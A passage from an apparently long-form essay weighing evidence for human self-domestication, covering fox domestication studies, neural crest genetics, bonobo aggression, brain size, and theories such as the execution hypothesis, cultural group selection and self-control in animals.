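|---|---|
| Inner part of the adrenal glands, and the nerves that prepare the body to fight or flee | Weaker reaction to threats |
| Pigment cells of the skin and coat | White patches |
| Bone and connective tissue at the front of the head | Shorter face and jaws |
| Cells that build the teeth | Smaller teeth |
| Cartilage of the ears | Floppy ears |

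According to the hypothesis, animals whose adrenal glands and nerves respond weakly are less likely to panic or attack when a person reaches for them. People who breed from the calmest animals therefore tend to choose those with slightly fewer neural crest cells, or with cells that migrate more slowly. The offspring inherit the shortage, which also affects the face, teeth and coat. Pigment cells have far to travel to the forehead, belly and paws, and where some never arrive, the hair grows white. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch expected many genes to contribute, each with a small effect, because a large defect in these cells causes serious disease.

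Trut's work on the foxes' white star supports one of these steps. In foxes with even one copy of the gene variant responsible, the precursors of pigment cells reach certain areas of skin about two days late, and many may die as a result. The hormonal changes fit less well, because corticosteroids come from the outer part of the adrenal gland, which neural crest cells do not form. Shepelev, Skobel and colleagues (2025), in *WBSCR Locus*, write that these cells influence the outer adrenal gland and the brain only indirectly, through contact with neighbouring tissue after they migrate. The best-documented hormonal change in the foxes, and any change in brain size, would therefore have to happen indirectly.

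### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced the foxes in Belyaev's experiment to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. A Canadian promoter sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. One genetic study tested 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all of them carried maternal DNA of Canadian origin. Photographs from the 1920s show friendly foxes on the Canadian farms. Some had white spots, which the farmers deliberately bred for, and a few had floppy ears as adults. So most of the traits existed before the experiment began.

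Lord and colleagues propose three conditions for counting a trait as a consequence of selection for tameness. It should appear, or quickly become more common, when the selection begins. It should be more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. And within the selected population, the tamer animals should be more likely to have it. They found no species in which any trait met all three. For the foxes, they give these frequencies:

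| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears that stay floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The two populations barely differ in floppy ears, the trait that popular writers like best. They differ greatly in white patches and curled tails, but chance could have produced those differences, since both populations descend from few animals. The researchers also knew Darwin's list of domestication traits, and may have unconsciously favoured foxes that matched it. Checking whether white-marked foxes are tamer than other foxes of the same line would settle this, but Lord and colleagues found no data on that. Belyaev's team also bred rats for tameness, and in those rats white spots and low fear were not inherited together.

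In one of two replies from defenders of the syndrome, the archaeologist Melinda Zeder argued that its presence in the founding foxes can't be evidence that it doesn't exist. She is right about that. Canadian farmers probably favoured calm foxes too, since calm ones breed better in captivity, so the traits could have arisen from earlier selection for tameness. But if farmers selected for docility and white spots at the same time, we can't tell from their foxes whether one caused the other. The main attraction of Belyaev's experiment was a clean test of that question.

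Wright and colleagues (2020) replied in *Defining the domestication syndrome* that the three conditions are too strict. They argued that nearly all domesticated animals share a small core of traits, but agreed with Lord and colleagues that there is little evidence that the same genes cause all of them.

None of this changes the main behavioural result, that tameness and the use of human gestures both responded to selection. The claim about faces is weaker. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, a 2021 study, compared the skulls of selected, unselected and wild foxes. The selected and unselected foxes hardly differed in shape, while both differed clearly from wild ones. Decades of intense selection for tameness had therefore changed the skull very little beyond what generations of farming had already done. An anthropologist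 could not tell from the farmed foxes' skulls which foxes had been tame. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the lighter faces of later *Homo sapiens* to date a fall in aggression.

### Do domesticated species share one cause?

The neural crest hypothesis explains why a set of traits should occur together, so it is only useful if they do. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, accept that domesticated animals are tamer than their wild relatives and differ from them in size, colour and brain, but the direction and extent of the changes vary. Brains are about 7 per cent smaller in domestic pigeons, relative to body size, and 35 per cent smaller in turkeys. Skulls have changed in many species, though not in the same way. Floppy ears and curly tails occur in certain breeds, and people may have selected these traits for their looks long after domestication.

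Even traits that change together need not share a gene, as with the guppies' colour and preference. The variants for two traits may instead lie close together on a chromosome, so that an animal usually inherits both. Researchers can distinguish this from a shared gene by crossing animals for more generations, because each generation gives the chromosomes more chances to break between the two variants. In chickens, several domestication traits seemed to map to the same places in the genome until more generations of crossing showed that the places were neighbouring but distinct.

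This difference matters for the relation between intelligence and prosociality. A covariance from neighbouring genetic variants can weaken within a few dozen generations and may not exist in another species, whereas one from a shared embryonic cell type should last much longer and recur across mammals.

Defenders of the neural crest hypothesis point to genetic evidence. Rubio and Summers (2022), in *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome*, compared 15 domesticated mammals with wild relatives at 11 genes that influence neural crest cells. In each gene, they counted the sites where protein-altering changes had accumulated unusually fast, a sign of selection. The domesticated species had more of these sites than their wild relatives in 10 of the 11 genes, but in only 3 of 11 control genes.

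The comparison is less convincing than the count makes it seem. Many of the wild relatives are distant. The study pairs the guinea pig with the capybara, the cat with the leopard and the pig with a South American peccary. The lineages in each pair separated millions of years before anyone kept animals, so much of the selection could have had nothing to do with domestication. Johnsson and colleagues had also pointed out that genes active in the neural crest have many other functions in the body. Evidence of selection on such a gene doesn't show which function mattered, or whether the change made any animal tamer.

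In *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, Gleeson and Wilson (2023) offer a rival explanation that needs no shared gene. In captivity, males no longer have to fight each other for mates, and females no longer choose among them. Food is plentiful and predators are few, but captivity also puts mothers under stress, and those that cope badly leave fewer young. Each of these changes alters selection on bodies and behaviour in much the same way in goats as in rabbits. For example, strong jaws and heavy skulls should become less useful to males that do not fight. Neural crest cells contribute to so many of the traits involved in mating that changes in reproduction would be bound to affect some of the tissues they form.

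The rival explanation fits the fox skulls well. Selected and unselected foxes both lived on farms, where people decided which animals mated, and both differ from wild foxes. But it does not explain why the selected foxes were friendlier or followed gestures better than the unselected ones, since both lines had the same disruption. Selection for tameness is still the best explanation of those differences. In humans, the rival explanation means that a change in how men competed for mates could have made faces lighter without any general selection against bad temper. This is close to McCall's argument about population density.

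### Genes that changed in humans

If humans domesticated themselves, some of the genes that changed in our lineage might be the same ones that changed in dogs and cattle. In 2017 Theofanopoulou and colleagues took genes that show signs of selection in modern humans since the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups. They compared these with genes that show signs of selection in dogs, cats, horses and cattle. They found 41 genes on both lists, more than expected by chance, and some of these are involved in the neural crest.

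An overlap like this can show that selection acted on the same genes, but not that it changed them in the same direction or that the changes affected temperament. A gene could be on the human list because of its role in the skin and on the cattle list because of its role in the brain. The signs of selection in domesticated animals may also come from recent breeding for milk or coat colour. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that humans became less aggressive.

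Zanella and colleagues went further in 2019 by experimenting on human cells. They studied *BAZ1B*, a gene on chromosome 7 that affects how tightly cells pack their DNA and hence which other genes are active. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome lack one copy of a stretch of this chromosome that includes *BAZ1B*. Shepelev and colleagues report that the syndrome occurs in one in 7,000 to one in 20,000 births. It causes distinctive facial features and extreme friendliness, even towards strangers. People with an extra copy of the same stretch often have autism.

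Zanella and colleagues took cells from people with missing or extra copies of the gene *BAZ1B*, turned the cells into neural crest cells in the laboratory, and reduced the gene's activity. The cells migrated less well, and the activity of many other neural crest genes changed. The researchers also compared modern human DNA with that of Neanderthals and Denisovans. Changes found in nearly all living people, but not in the extinct groups, were unusually common in the regions that regulate *BAZ1B* and the genes it influences.

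Rubio and Summers describe this as strong support for human self-domestication. It is good evidence that changes in neural crest genes helped to give modern humans their faces. The evidence about behaviour is much weaker, because experiments on migrating cells in a dish cannot measure temperament. In Williams-Beuren syndrome the facial features and the friendliness occur together, but the usual deletion removes about two dozen genes, and different ones may be responsible for each. Shepelev and colleagues associate *BAZ1B* with the face, and name *GTF2I* and a related gene as the main candidates for the friendliness. In dogs, too, variants in and near *GTF2I* are associated with how much attention the animal pays to people. If this division is right, a change in *BAZ1B* could have given *Homo sapiens* a smaller face without changing sociability.

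Williams-Beuren syndrome also usually involves intellectual disability and anxiety, so the deletion that makes people much more sociable also impairs many of their mental abilities. A rare deletion is a poor guide to the small variants on which evolution mostly works, and different genes within the deleted stretch may again cause the different effects. Still, the syndrome is one more reason not to assume that genes for friendliness also make people more intelligent.

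### Bonobos and elephants

Bonobos are the usual example of a wild species that domesticated itself. They have smaller teeth and jaws than chimpanzees, and nobody has seen one kill another adult in the wild. Hare and Wrangham, among others, think that aggressive male bonobos had fewer offspring, partly because females joined forces against them.

In 2024 Mouginot and colleagues compared aggression in male bonobos and chimpanzees by following individual males all day in three bonobo communities in the Democratic Republic of Congo and two chimpanzee communities at Gombe in Tanzania. Male bonobos were aggressive towards other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees were, and the difference remained when the researchers counted only fights with physical contact. Male bonobos were less aggressive than male chimpanzees towards females. In both species, the more aggressive males mated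 more often.

Bonobos could still be gentler than chimpanzees even if their males are aggressive more often. Male chimpanzees fight in coalitions and sometimes kill, so they may avoid starting quarrels because the risk is greater. Bonobo aggression could be more frequent and still do much less damage. The link between aggression and mating is harder to reconcile with self-domestication. If aggressive males father more young, selection currently favours aggression in bonobos. Mating is only a proxy for fatherhood, and selection may have worked differently in the past, but the claim that bonobos evolved under selection against male aggression now needs direct evidence. Bonobo brains are also, if anything, slightly smaller than chimpanzee brains, so they provide no evidence that greater tolerance leads to larger brains.

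Elephants seem to better support the idea that intelligence and gentleness go together. In 2023 Raviv and colleagues proposed that elephants, too, domesticated themselves. They pointed to low aggression, frequent helping, a long childhood, playfulness in adults and complex calls, and found that some genes under selection in elephants were ones other researchers had associated with domestication. Elephants also have the largest brains of any land animal.

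The proposal is hard to test because the nearest living relatives of elephants are manatees and hyraxes, which are too distant to be a useful comparison. Chimpanzees at least show what the ancestors of bonobos might have been like, but nobody knows whether the ancestors of elephants were more aggressive than elephants are now. Adult bulls also become dangerous to other elephants and to people during musth, a yearly period when their testosterone rises steeply. A long childhood and a habit of helping the young could have evolved simply because elephants live long and have few calves. Without evidence that aggression fell, elephants show only that a large brain and a cooperative family life can exist in the same animal, which humans already show.

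### Brains under domestication

Of all the domestication traits, a smaller brain would most directly suggest a trade-off between tameness and intelligence, but the data are poorer than one might expect. Lord and colleagues found good evidence that the brain has shrunk relative to the body in only one species, the pig. Dogs have relatively smaller brains than modern wolves, but they descend from an extinct wolf that may have been smaller than living wolves, and the comparison is sensitive to body size. One study of rabbits compared eight wild animals with eight purebred ones that were four times as heavy.

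Where brains did shrink, the cause may be life in captivity rather than tameness. A pig in a sty doesn't have to find food or watch for wolves, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so selection may favour a smaller brain even if the pig's temper stays the same. The foxes help to separate these explanations because the selected and unselected lines had the same cages and food. If tameness itself shrinks brains, the selected foxes should have smaller brains than the unselected ones.

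In 2021 Erin Hecht and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 male foxes from the tame line, the aggressive line and an ordinary farm population. The tame foxes' brains were no smaller than those of the ordinary foxes. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the nerve cells' bodies, than the ordinary foxes. Much of the enlargement was in the same places in both lines, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control impulses, and the amygdala, which is important for fear.

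Selection in opposite directions had thus changed the brain in much the same way. Strong recent selection on any kind of behaviour towards people might enlarge these regions, or the two lines might share some feature of their history that the ordinary foxes lack. Either way, nobody could tell from the volume of these regions whether a fox was tame or aggressive. The 2021 skull study found that wild foxes had more space for the brain than either farmed population, so farm life or breeding for fur probably did more to shrink fox brains than selection for tameness did.

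Researchers have bred for tameness alone and then measured brain size in only one mammal. The animals became tame within a few dozen generations, and their brains did not shrink. The decrease in human brain size since the Ice Age, whatever its date, is therefore poor evidence that humans domesticated themselves or that becoming gentler made them less intelligent.

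## How early humans may have selected against aggression

Belyaev decided which foxes could breed, but nobody did this for early humans. If people evolved to be less aggressive, aggressive people must have left fewer surviving children for some other reason. This is hard to explain because in most primates that live in groups with several males, the best fighter becomes the alpha male and tends to father the most young.

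### Fights within groups and killings between them

Wrangham estimates that people attack members of their own group a hundredth to a thousandth as often as chimpanzees do. His estimate comes from two populations of chimpanzees and one population of recently settled hunter-gatherers. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers followed male chimpanzees at Gombe for 7,309 hours. The typical male was involved in a physical attack, as attacker or victim, about once every 77 hours, or once every six days if he was active for twelve hours a day. At a hundredth to a thousandth of that rate, a man would get into a physical fight once every two to eighteen years. Even a tenfold error would leave a large difference between the species. But one human population can't show how much humans vary, and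 people can hide violence from an anthropologist.

Humans and chimpanzees are much more alike in how often they kill outsiders. Wrangham reports that death rates from fighting between groups are of the same order of magnitude in chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers. The chimpanzee rate comes from nine communities that researchers watched for a combined 158 years. They attributed 32 adult and adolescent deaths to other communities, but saw only 11 of the attacks. In the other cases, they found five bodies, and 16 chimpanzees disappeared. Scientific American's *Quitting the hominid fight club* counts just 31 directly observed killings between groups since 1960, and 17 of the victims were infants.

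Rates of killing also differ widely between sites. Eastern chimpanzees kill their neighbours far more often than western ones, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports that one community at Loango in Gabon killed 0.8 outsiders a year and one at Ngogo in Uganda killed 1.38. Human disturbance doesn't seem to explain these differences. The University of New Mexico's *Aggression and death in chimpanzee communities* describes a comparison of 18 communities that found no correlation between disturbance and lethal attacks.

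The human rate comes from recent societies, which may have been more warlike than earlier ones. In Mongabay's *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (2014), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson argues that war is a recent cultural invention, with no traces before about 12,000 years ago. That date is slightly too late, since many skeletons more than 13,000 years old in the Jebel Sahaba cemetery in Sudan have spear or arrow wounds. Older skeletons are so rare that their lack of such wounds is weak evidence of peace.

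In *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, Gómez and colleagues (2016) collected the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species and calculated the share caused by members of the same species, including killings of infants. The average was about 0.3 per cent. Closely related species had similar rates, so the researchers could use the family tree to predict the rate for the first humans. They predicted about 2 per cent, and records of prehistoric people gave a similar figure.

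Humans therefore seem to have inherited a high rate of killing, which did not fall much when our species appeared. But Gómez and colleagues counted ambushes, brawls and infanticides together, whether or not the victim belonged to the killer's group. Deaths from brawls could therefore fall and deaths from executions rise without changing the total. We still need to explain why hot-tempered violence within groups became so rare while planned killing did not.

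### Language and the safe killing of a tyrant

Darwin suggested part of an answer in *The Descent of Man*, where he wrote that "violent and quarrelsome men often come to a bloody end". Boehm developed the idea into what Wrangham calls the *execution hypothesis*, which holds that communities selected against aggression by killing their most aggressive men.

Wrangham's version begins with a group whose alpha male has beaten every other man in single combat. He takes the best food and has sex with whomever he likes, by force if necessary. A man who challenges him alone will probably get hurt. Several men together could kill the alpha, but the first to suggest it might be talking to one of his allies. Language lets the men sound each other out, agree on a victim and choose a time and place. They can attack while he is asleep or unarmed, at little risk to themselves. If the victims are usually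 men who fly into a rage when challenged, such men leave fewer children, and the genes behind their tempers become rarer over the generations. The killers' capacity for planned violence does not have to decline, because it depends on partly different brain mechanisms.

A coalition that can kill the strongest man can kill anyone. Boehm thought that cheats, troublemakers and persistently selfish people were soon in danger too. Wrangham compares generosity and conformity under this threat to a tax that people impose on themselves to avoid a worse loss.

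In this account, intelligence allows people to select for docility. The conspirators have to imagine a future event, share an intention and keep a secret, and these abilities also make them better at killing.

Attacks among chimpanzees suggest what coalitions do without these abilities. Boehm collected 13 severe attacks by groups of chimpanzees on adult males of their own community, and concluded that chimpanzees, like people, single out bullies. Wrangham reviewed the same cases and disagreed. Alpha males were attackers six times and victims only three times, and the leader of the attack either became the alpha or already was. At Mahale in Tanzania, for example, an alpha called Pimu bit a rival's hand while the two were grooming, and they fought. Nine minutes later, four other males arrived and attacked the wounded Pimu. They kept returning to him for more than two hours, although two males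 tried to defend him. Pimu died, and the leader of the attack became the alpha.

This attack was apparently unplanned, and the community still had an alpha afterwards. Chimpanzees raiding their neighbours do not need to discuss whom to attack, because any outsider will do, but to kill a particular member of their own group they would have to agree on a target. There are only thirteen cases, three of which researchers know just from the aftermath, but none suggests that chimpanzees can get rid of tyrants.

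### How many executions would be enough

Rare executions could have had a large effect over many generations. Suppose that in every generation a population kills the most aggressive 1 per cent of its men before they have children, and that 35 per cent of the variation in aggression is genetic, as in the foxes' defensive reactions. The surviving men are on average 0.027 standard deviations less aggressive than all the men were. The women's average does not change, so the average for both parents falls by half as much. Multiplying that by 0.35 gives the fall in their children's average, which is 0.0047 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, average aggression would fall by three standard deviations in about 640 generations, or 16,000 years, and the average person would then be calmer than almost anyone in the original population. Wrangham allows at least 12,000 generations for selection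 against aggression.

But the result depends heavily on when the men die. A tyrant who fathers children at twice the usual rate but is executed halfway through his fertile years leaves as many children as an average man, so his execution doesn't select against aggression. The hypothesis therefore holds only if communities killed aggressive men early or stopped them from having extra children.

The other men must also want the alpha dead. Wrangham acknowledges that no one seems to have modelled when this would be true of planned killings. The group might lose its best defender, and each man would prefer to let the others take the risk of attacking him. Careful planning reduces that risk, but the group might still lose its best defender.

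### Executions among hunter-gatherers

Boehm's evidence comes mainly from anthropologists' accounts of nomadic hunter-gatherers, who have no alpha males like those of other primates. When a man tries to dominate the others, they ridicule him, then reprimand or shun him, and may finally kill him. The community often chooses one of his relatives to ambush him, which probably makes his family less likely to take revenge. Wrangham writes that anthropologists have recorded capital punishment among nomadic hunter-gatherers on every continent. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* also names antisocial men with a history of selfish aggression as the most likely to be executed.

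These accounts show that a few dozen people without police or courts can remove a violent man. It is much less clear how often they did so, because the practice tended to disappear before anyone could study it in detail. Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, quote Wrangham's own view that past rates of execution are impossible to quantify.

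One of the few careful records concerns the Ache of Paraguay. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) cites a study of 87 deaths among Ache men aged 15 to 54 during 80 years of life in the forest. Only one man was killed by a member of his own band. That is close to the 1 per cent in the calculation above, but the victim was a teenager, who is unlikely to have been a tyrant, and a single death can't establish a rate. The two men with the most surviving children were reportedly peaceful, hard-working and good to women. Aggression evidently wasn't the best way for an Ache man to have a large family, even though executions were rare or absent.

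Perhaps the threat of execution was enough to restrain most men. This would explain peaceful behaviour but would weaken the genetic argument, since a hot-tempered man who controls himself survives and passes on his temper. Other punishments may also have worked. Wrangham cites Del Savio and Mameli's argument that groups could exclude an aggressive man from food and other resources without killing him. He replies that nobody has shown that ostracism works without the threat of execution. This is a fair objection, but there is just as little direct evidence that executions were common enough in the Pleistocene to select against aggression.

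### The date of language and the Neanderthals

Wrangham argues that any explanation must apply to *Homo sapiens* alone, because only our species has the lightly built face that he takes as a sign of docility. He therefore rejects lethal weapons as the main cause. The wooden spears from Schöningen, in Germany, are at least 400,000 years old, and Neanderthals also had dangerous weapons. Bows and arrows appeared 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, too late to be the cause.

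Language meets Wrangham's requirement only if our ancestors could plan a killing in words by about 300,000 years ago and Neanderthals could not. According to McCall, estimates of when language began range from the early days of the genus *Homo* to 50,000 years ago. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a proposal by Progovac and Benítez-Burraco that 200,000 years ago people may still have spoken in compounds of no more than two words. On that view, language and docility developed together, and sophisticated language came too late to start the process. Planer thinks it more likely that language evolved gradually over about 1.5 million years. In that case, people could have gossiped about bullies long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Wrangham admits that nobody has explained why our ancestors alone would have developed sophisticated language before they became more tolerant.

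Wrangham's requirement that the cause be unique to our species depends on reading lightly built faces as a sign of a mild temper, which the fox skulls make doubtful. Injuries are more direct evidence, and a 2018 comparison by Beier and colleagues, which Wrangham cites, found head injuries in about 5 per cent of both Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*. Hunting accidents can leave the same marks as fights, so this doesn't prove that the two species were equally aggressive. But if the faces aren't reliable evidence of temperament, there is little reason to think that the cause must have been unique to our species, and gradual explanations such as Planer's become more plausible.

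Kimbrough and colleagues also ask why the violent men would not form a coalition of their own. A few aggressive brothers could protect one another and suppress everyone else, and language would help them plan too. Wrangham's theory works only if the larger coalition wins most of these conflicts. That seems likely in a small nomadic band, where the others can outnumber the brothers or move away from them, but it is still an assumption.

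Kimbrough and colleagues propose that band elders killed or neglected the infants of aggressive parents. This would have been safer than attacking the parents and would have needed only a couple of words. Some hunter-gatherers did kill many infants. Among the Ache, infanticide and homicide were the most common causes of death before weaning. But there is little evidence that people chose the victims by their parents' temper. In a survey of more than 100 societies that practised infanticide, the recorded reasons included a hated father, along with weakness, premature birth and the death of a parent. Kimbrough and colleagues suggest a good test, which is to check Palaeolithic skeletons for genetic variants associated with reactive aggression. If they are right, these variants should be more common in infants than in adults.

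### Choosing mates and partners

Other theories hold that gentler people did better because others preferred their company. For example, women who chose less aggressive men might have gained more help with their children. In support of this, Gleeson and Kushnick found in 2018 that men are relatively short in societies where women have higher status, as one would expect if fighting matters less to men's success there. Better self-control and shared childcare may also have reduced aggression.

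The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises how people chose their work partners. He thinks that about 400,000 years ago people could no longer find enough food alone, and that selfish or violent people then ate less because nobody wanted to hunt or gather with them.

Wrangham objects to both theories on the grounds that a strong enough man can take what others refuse to give him. Male chimpanzees and baboons often force females to mate with them, and male lions can feed on prey that lionesses killed. Choosing gentle mates or partners would therefore reduce aggression only after someone had restrained the men who ignored other people's choices.

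Female bonobos join forces against aggressive males, which seems to protect the females without preventing those males from having the most young. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) compared 189 bonobos and chimpanzees in 22 zoo groups. They found no overall difference in aggression between the species, but female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. Among the wild bonobos that Mouginot and colleagues studied, the two males with the highest rates of physical aggression had fathered 80 per cent of the offspring sired by males in the study. This further weakens the bonobo case for self-domestication and suggests that a coalition can limit bullying without selecting against it.

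### Competition between groups

In Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's theory of *cultural group selection*, communities develop different customs because people copy their neighbours. Suppose one community shares its meat and punishes members who fight, while a nearby community does neither. The sharing community's customs may spread because it wins more conflicts, attracts more immigrants or is imitated by others. If those customs last for many generations, people who easily learn and follow rules will avoid punishment and have more children, and genes that make rule-following easier will become more common. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls the resulting awareness of social rules, and readiness to learn them, a *norm psychology*.

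An advantage of this theory is that customs can survive migration. Newcomers bring their genes but can adopt the local rules, so neighbouring communities can remain culturally different even when they are genetically almost the same. Wrangham accepts that the process probably shaped much human behaviour, but he knows of no documented case of it causing genetic change, and he doubts that culture was sophisticated enough 300,000 years ago. People of that time used ochre, made tools from carefully prepared stone, and carried stone over long distances, but this evidence doesn't show whether they had shared rules about fighting.

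He also questions whether groups fight better when their members are gentle with one another. Chimpanzees raid effectively without such gentleness, and human societies that go to war more often tend to have more violence between individuals. Boyd and Richerson's theory can avoid this objection if the custom that spread was a specific rule, such as executing bullies. Henrich similarly describes communities that punish offenders more and more severely until they kill them. The two theories would then complement each other. Competition between groups would explain how the custom spread, and the executions would explain why violent men had fewer children.

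Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed in 2007 that altruism and war evolved together, and their explanation does not rely on culture. In their computer simulation, individuals inherit whether they are altruistic or selfish towards their group and whether they are hostile or tolerant towards outsiders. Altruists help their group to their own disadvantage, and hostile individuals lose the benefits of peaceful exchange with other groups, so neither trait is an advantage on its own. But individuals with both traits, whom researchers call *parochial altruists*, fight for their group, and groups with many of them tend to win wars and replace the losers. The simulated populations usually settled into one of two states, either with mostly selfish, tolerant individuals and rare wars, or with many parochial altruists and frequent wars.

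The simulation shows that war could favour altruism, but not that it did. Chimpanzees die in conflicts between groups at a similar rate to hunter-gatherers, and their groups differ genetically about as much as human ones, so Wrangham asks why the same process didn't make chimpanzees altruistic. He also points out that human bands last long enough to take in many immigrants, which mixes genes between bands. If Ferguson is roughly right about how old war is, the process also had too little time to shape our species. And an altruist who risks his life in battle could still be aggressive towards members of his own group.

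### Population density and competition for wives

McCall's explanation relies on population density rather than conspiracies or wars. He notes that a small, isolated band can by chance have many more women than men, or the reverse. A woman who can't find an unmarried man nearby may become a second wife, whereas a man without a partner usually waits. In sparse populations men therefore tend to marry late, and many young men compete for few women. Where bands live closer together, people can look for a partner in another band. There, a man who fights to impress women also stands out less because he has many rivals, but he still risks injury.

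McCall tested the first part of this argument with data on 339 hunter-gatherer societies, leaving out 91 mainly coastal ones whose population density is hard to measure. In his statistical model, each additional person per square kilometre is associated with about 74 per cent fewer polygamous marriages and a 43 per cent smaller gap between the ages at which men and women first marry. That is a large increase in density for most hunter-gatherers. The two main analyses covered fewer than 90 societies each, because many records lack information on marriage.

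McCall measured marriages, not violence. He relies on other studies to link the two, and they find more violence among hunter-gatherers where polygamous marriage is more common. Low population density doesn't always lead to polygamy. Arctic peoples live at very low densities, but most of their marriages are monogamous because a man can't catch enough to feed two families. In many other mammals, including chimpanzees, denser populations fight more rather than less.

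Population density explains the later fossils better than a single change in language does. Populations grew at the end of the Ice Age and afterwards, while faces were still becoming less robust. Neanderthals, who had heavy faces, probably lived at lower densities than the Africans of their time. Density explains the earlier period less well. Wrangham cites genetic evidence that the breeding population of *Homo sapiens* shrank between 200,000 and about 50,000 years ago, when faces were supposedly already becoming lighter. He also objects that density alone would not stop an alpha male. Density could well have contributed to the later change without having started the overall trend.

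### Which explanations need intelligence first

Only some of these theories make intelligence a cause of docility.

| Explanation | Mental ability needed beforehand | Would it also apply to Neanderthals? |
|---|---|---|
| Executions | Language good enough for secret plans | Only if they had such language |
| Infanticide by elders | Very simple language, and knowing that children take after their parents | Probably |
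| Cultural group selection | Learning and enforcing shared rules | If they had such rules |
| Altruism and war | Little more than chimpanzees have | Yes, and to chimpanzees |
| Female choice | Little more than other apes have | Yes |
| Choice of work partners | Planning together and remembering who cooperates | If they depended on joint hunting |
| Population density | None | Less, because they were more thinly spread |

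If population density or female choice was the main cause of selection against aggression, large brains may have evolved before mild tempers without helping to produce them. If executions or cultural rules were the main cause, intelligence made the selection possible, which fits the fossil evidence that large brains came first.

Coalitions are the most convincing explanation of how early humans overcame tyrants, since theories of mate and partner choice also require them. It is much less certain that coalitions usually killed the tyrant, that they needed advanced language to do so, or that they began about 300,000 years ago.

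### Tolerance towards one's own group

A coalition of neighbours has a reason to punish people who harm its members. A man who kills a stranger harms his neighbours only if the stranger's group retaliates, and they may value him as a defender. Executions would therefore make people safer to live with but not necessarily more peaceful towards outsiders. Choi and Bowles's theory leads to the same combination more directly, because hostility to outsiders is one of the two traits that spread.

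However, who counts as a member of the group can change. *Honor in the Wild* cites Richerson and Boyd for the view that people are also prosocial towards strangers whom they recognise as members of their own cultural group. Such a group can include millions of people who share a language or religion but never meet. Cultural group selection can explain this better than executions can, because customs and symbols can spread far beyond the few dozen people who might plan a killing together.

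By Boehm's account, even members of the group could die because others thought they brought bad luck. Selection by such a coalition favours conformity to its rules, whether or not they are fair. It also acts only on aggression that the coalition notices and resents. A man who planned to ambush an unpopular neighbour, and made sure beforehand that everyone else agreed, would have been in little danger.

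## Self-control, shared childcare and learning from others

A man who plans an ambush has to hide his anger until the right moment. He needs some of the same self-control to share a camp for months with neighbours who annoy him. Larger brains might therefore have made people more tolerant by giving them better control over their impulses, without anyone having to kill the most violent men. Shared childcare and learning from others could also have linked intelligence with tolerance without executions.

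### Self-control in 36 species

In 2014 Evan MacLean, Brian Hare and dozens of colleagues published a comparison of self-control in 36 species of mammals and birds, from sparrows to elephants. *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015) describes the two tasks they gave to 567 animals. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food out of an opaque tube by reaching in from the side. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube and counted an error if the animal reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly found food in one container and then watched the experimenter move it to another. An animal that still searched the old container had failed to suppress a habit.

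Hare expected species with complicated social lives to do best, since an animal living among rivals should avoid picking a fight with the wrong one. The data showed no sign of this, and in *Absolute Brain Size Matters* (2018) Hare recalls telling a junior colleague to find anything else. Absolute brain size predicted the scores best, and species that ate a wider range of foods also did better. In *Survival of the Friendliest* (2017), Hare reports that brain size explained up to 70 per cent of the variation among primates.

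Since the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, Hare infers that our ancestors gained self-control as their brains grew. This is plausible, but a large brain doesn't provide self-control by itself. Children's brains approach adult size at about age four, but children don't show more self-control than other apes until about age six. The brain regions involved in self-control keep developing until the mid-20s.

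The two tasks may also be poor measures of self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that these birds did as well as great apes on the cylinder task, despite having far smaller brains. It also points out that each animal had only one trial on the A-not-B task, compared with ten on the cylinder task. New Caledonian crows did much better on the A-not-B task after they were trained to follow human hands, so some animals may fail because they lose track of the hand.

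Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reanalysed the primate data and came to a different conclusion about social life. Across 18 species, A-not-B scores rose with group size and with the distance a group travels each day. Cylinder scores were more closely associated with diet. They think the A-not-B task measures an ability that holds groups together. A monkey that wants to keep eating when the others move off has to stop or lose its group, and this happens more often in large groups that travel far. Monkeys and apes were the only animals that clearly beat chance on this task.

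Their analysis shows that these measurements vary together but does little to explain why. Eighteen species is a small sample, and Dunbar and Shultz didn't correct for the similarity of closely related species, on the grounds that earlier studies had found no effect of shared ancestry. They also argue that the tests of "inhibition" measure different skills, because scores on most of them don't correlate. But some of those comparisons involved only four to seven species, too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

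Both analyses are compatible with the idea that larger brains gave primates more self-control, but they differ on whether primates needed it mainly for finding food or for living together. Neither task involves a rival, though. Dunbar and Shultz describe a more relevant experiment on wild hamadryas baboons. Males held back from challenging a rival for his female if she showed a close interest in him, even when they knew from earlier contests that they could beat him.

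### Hare's two steps

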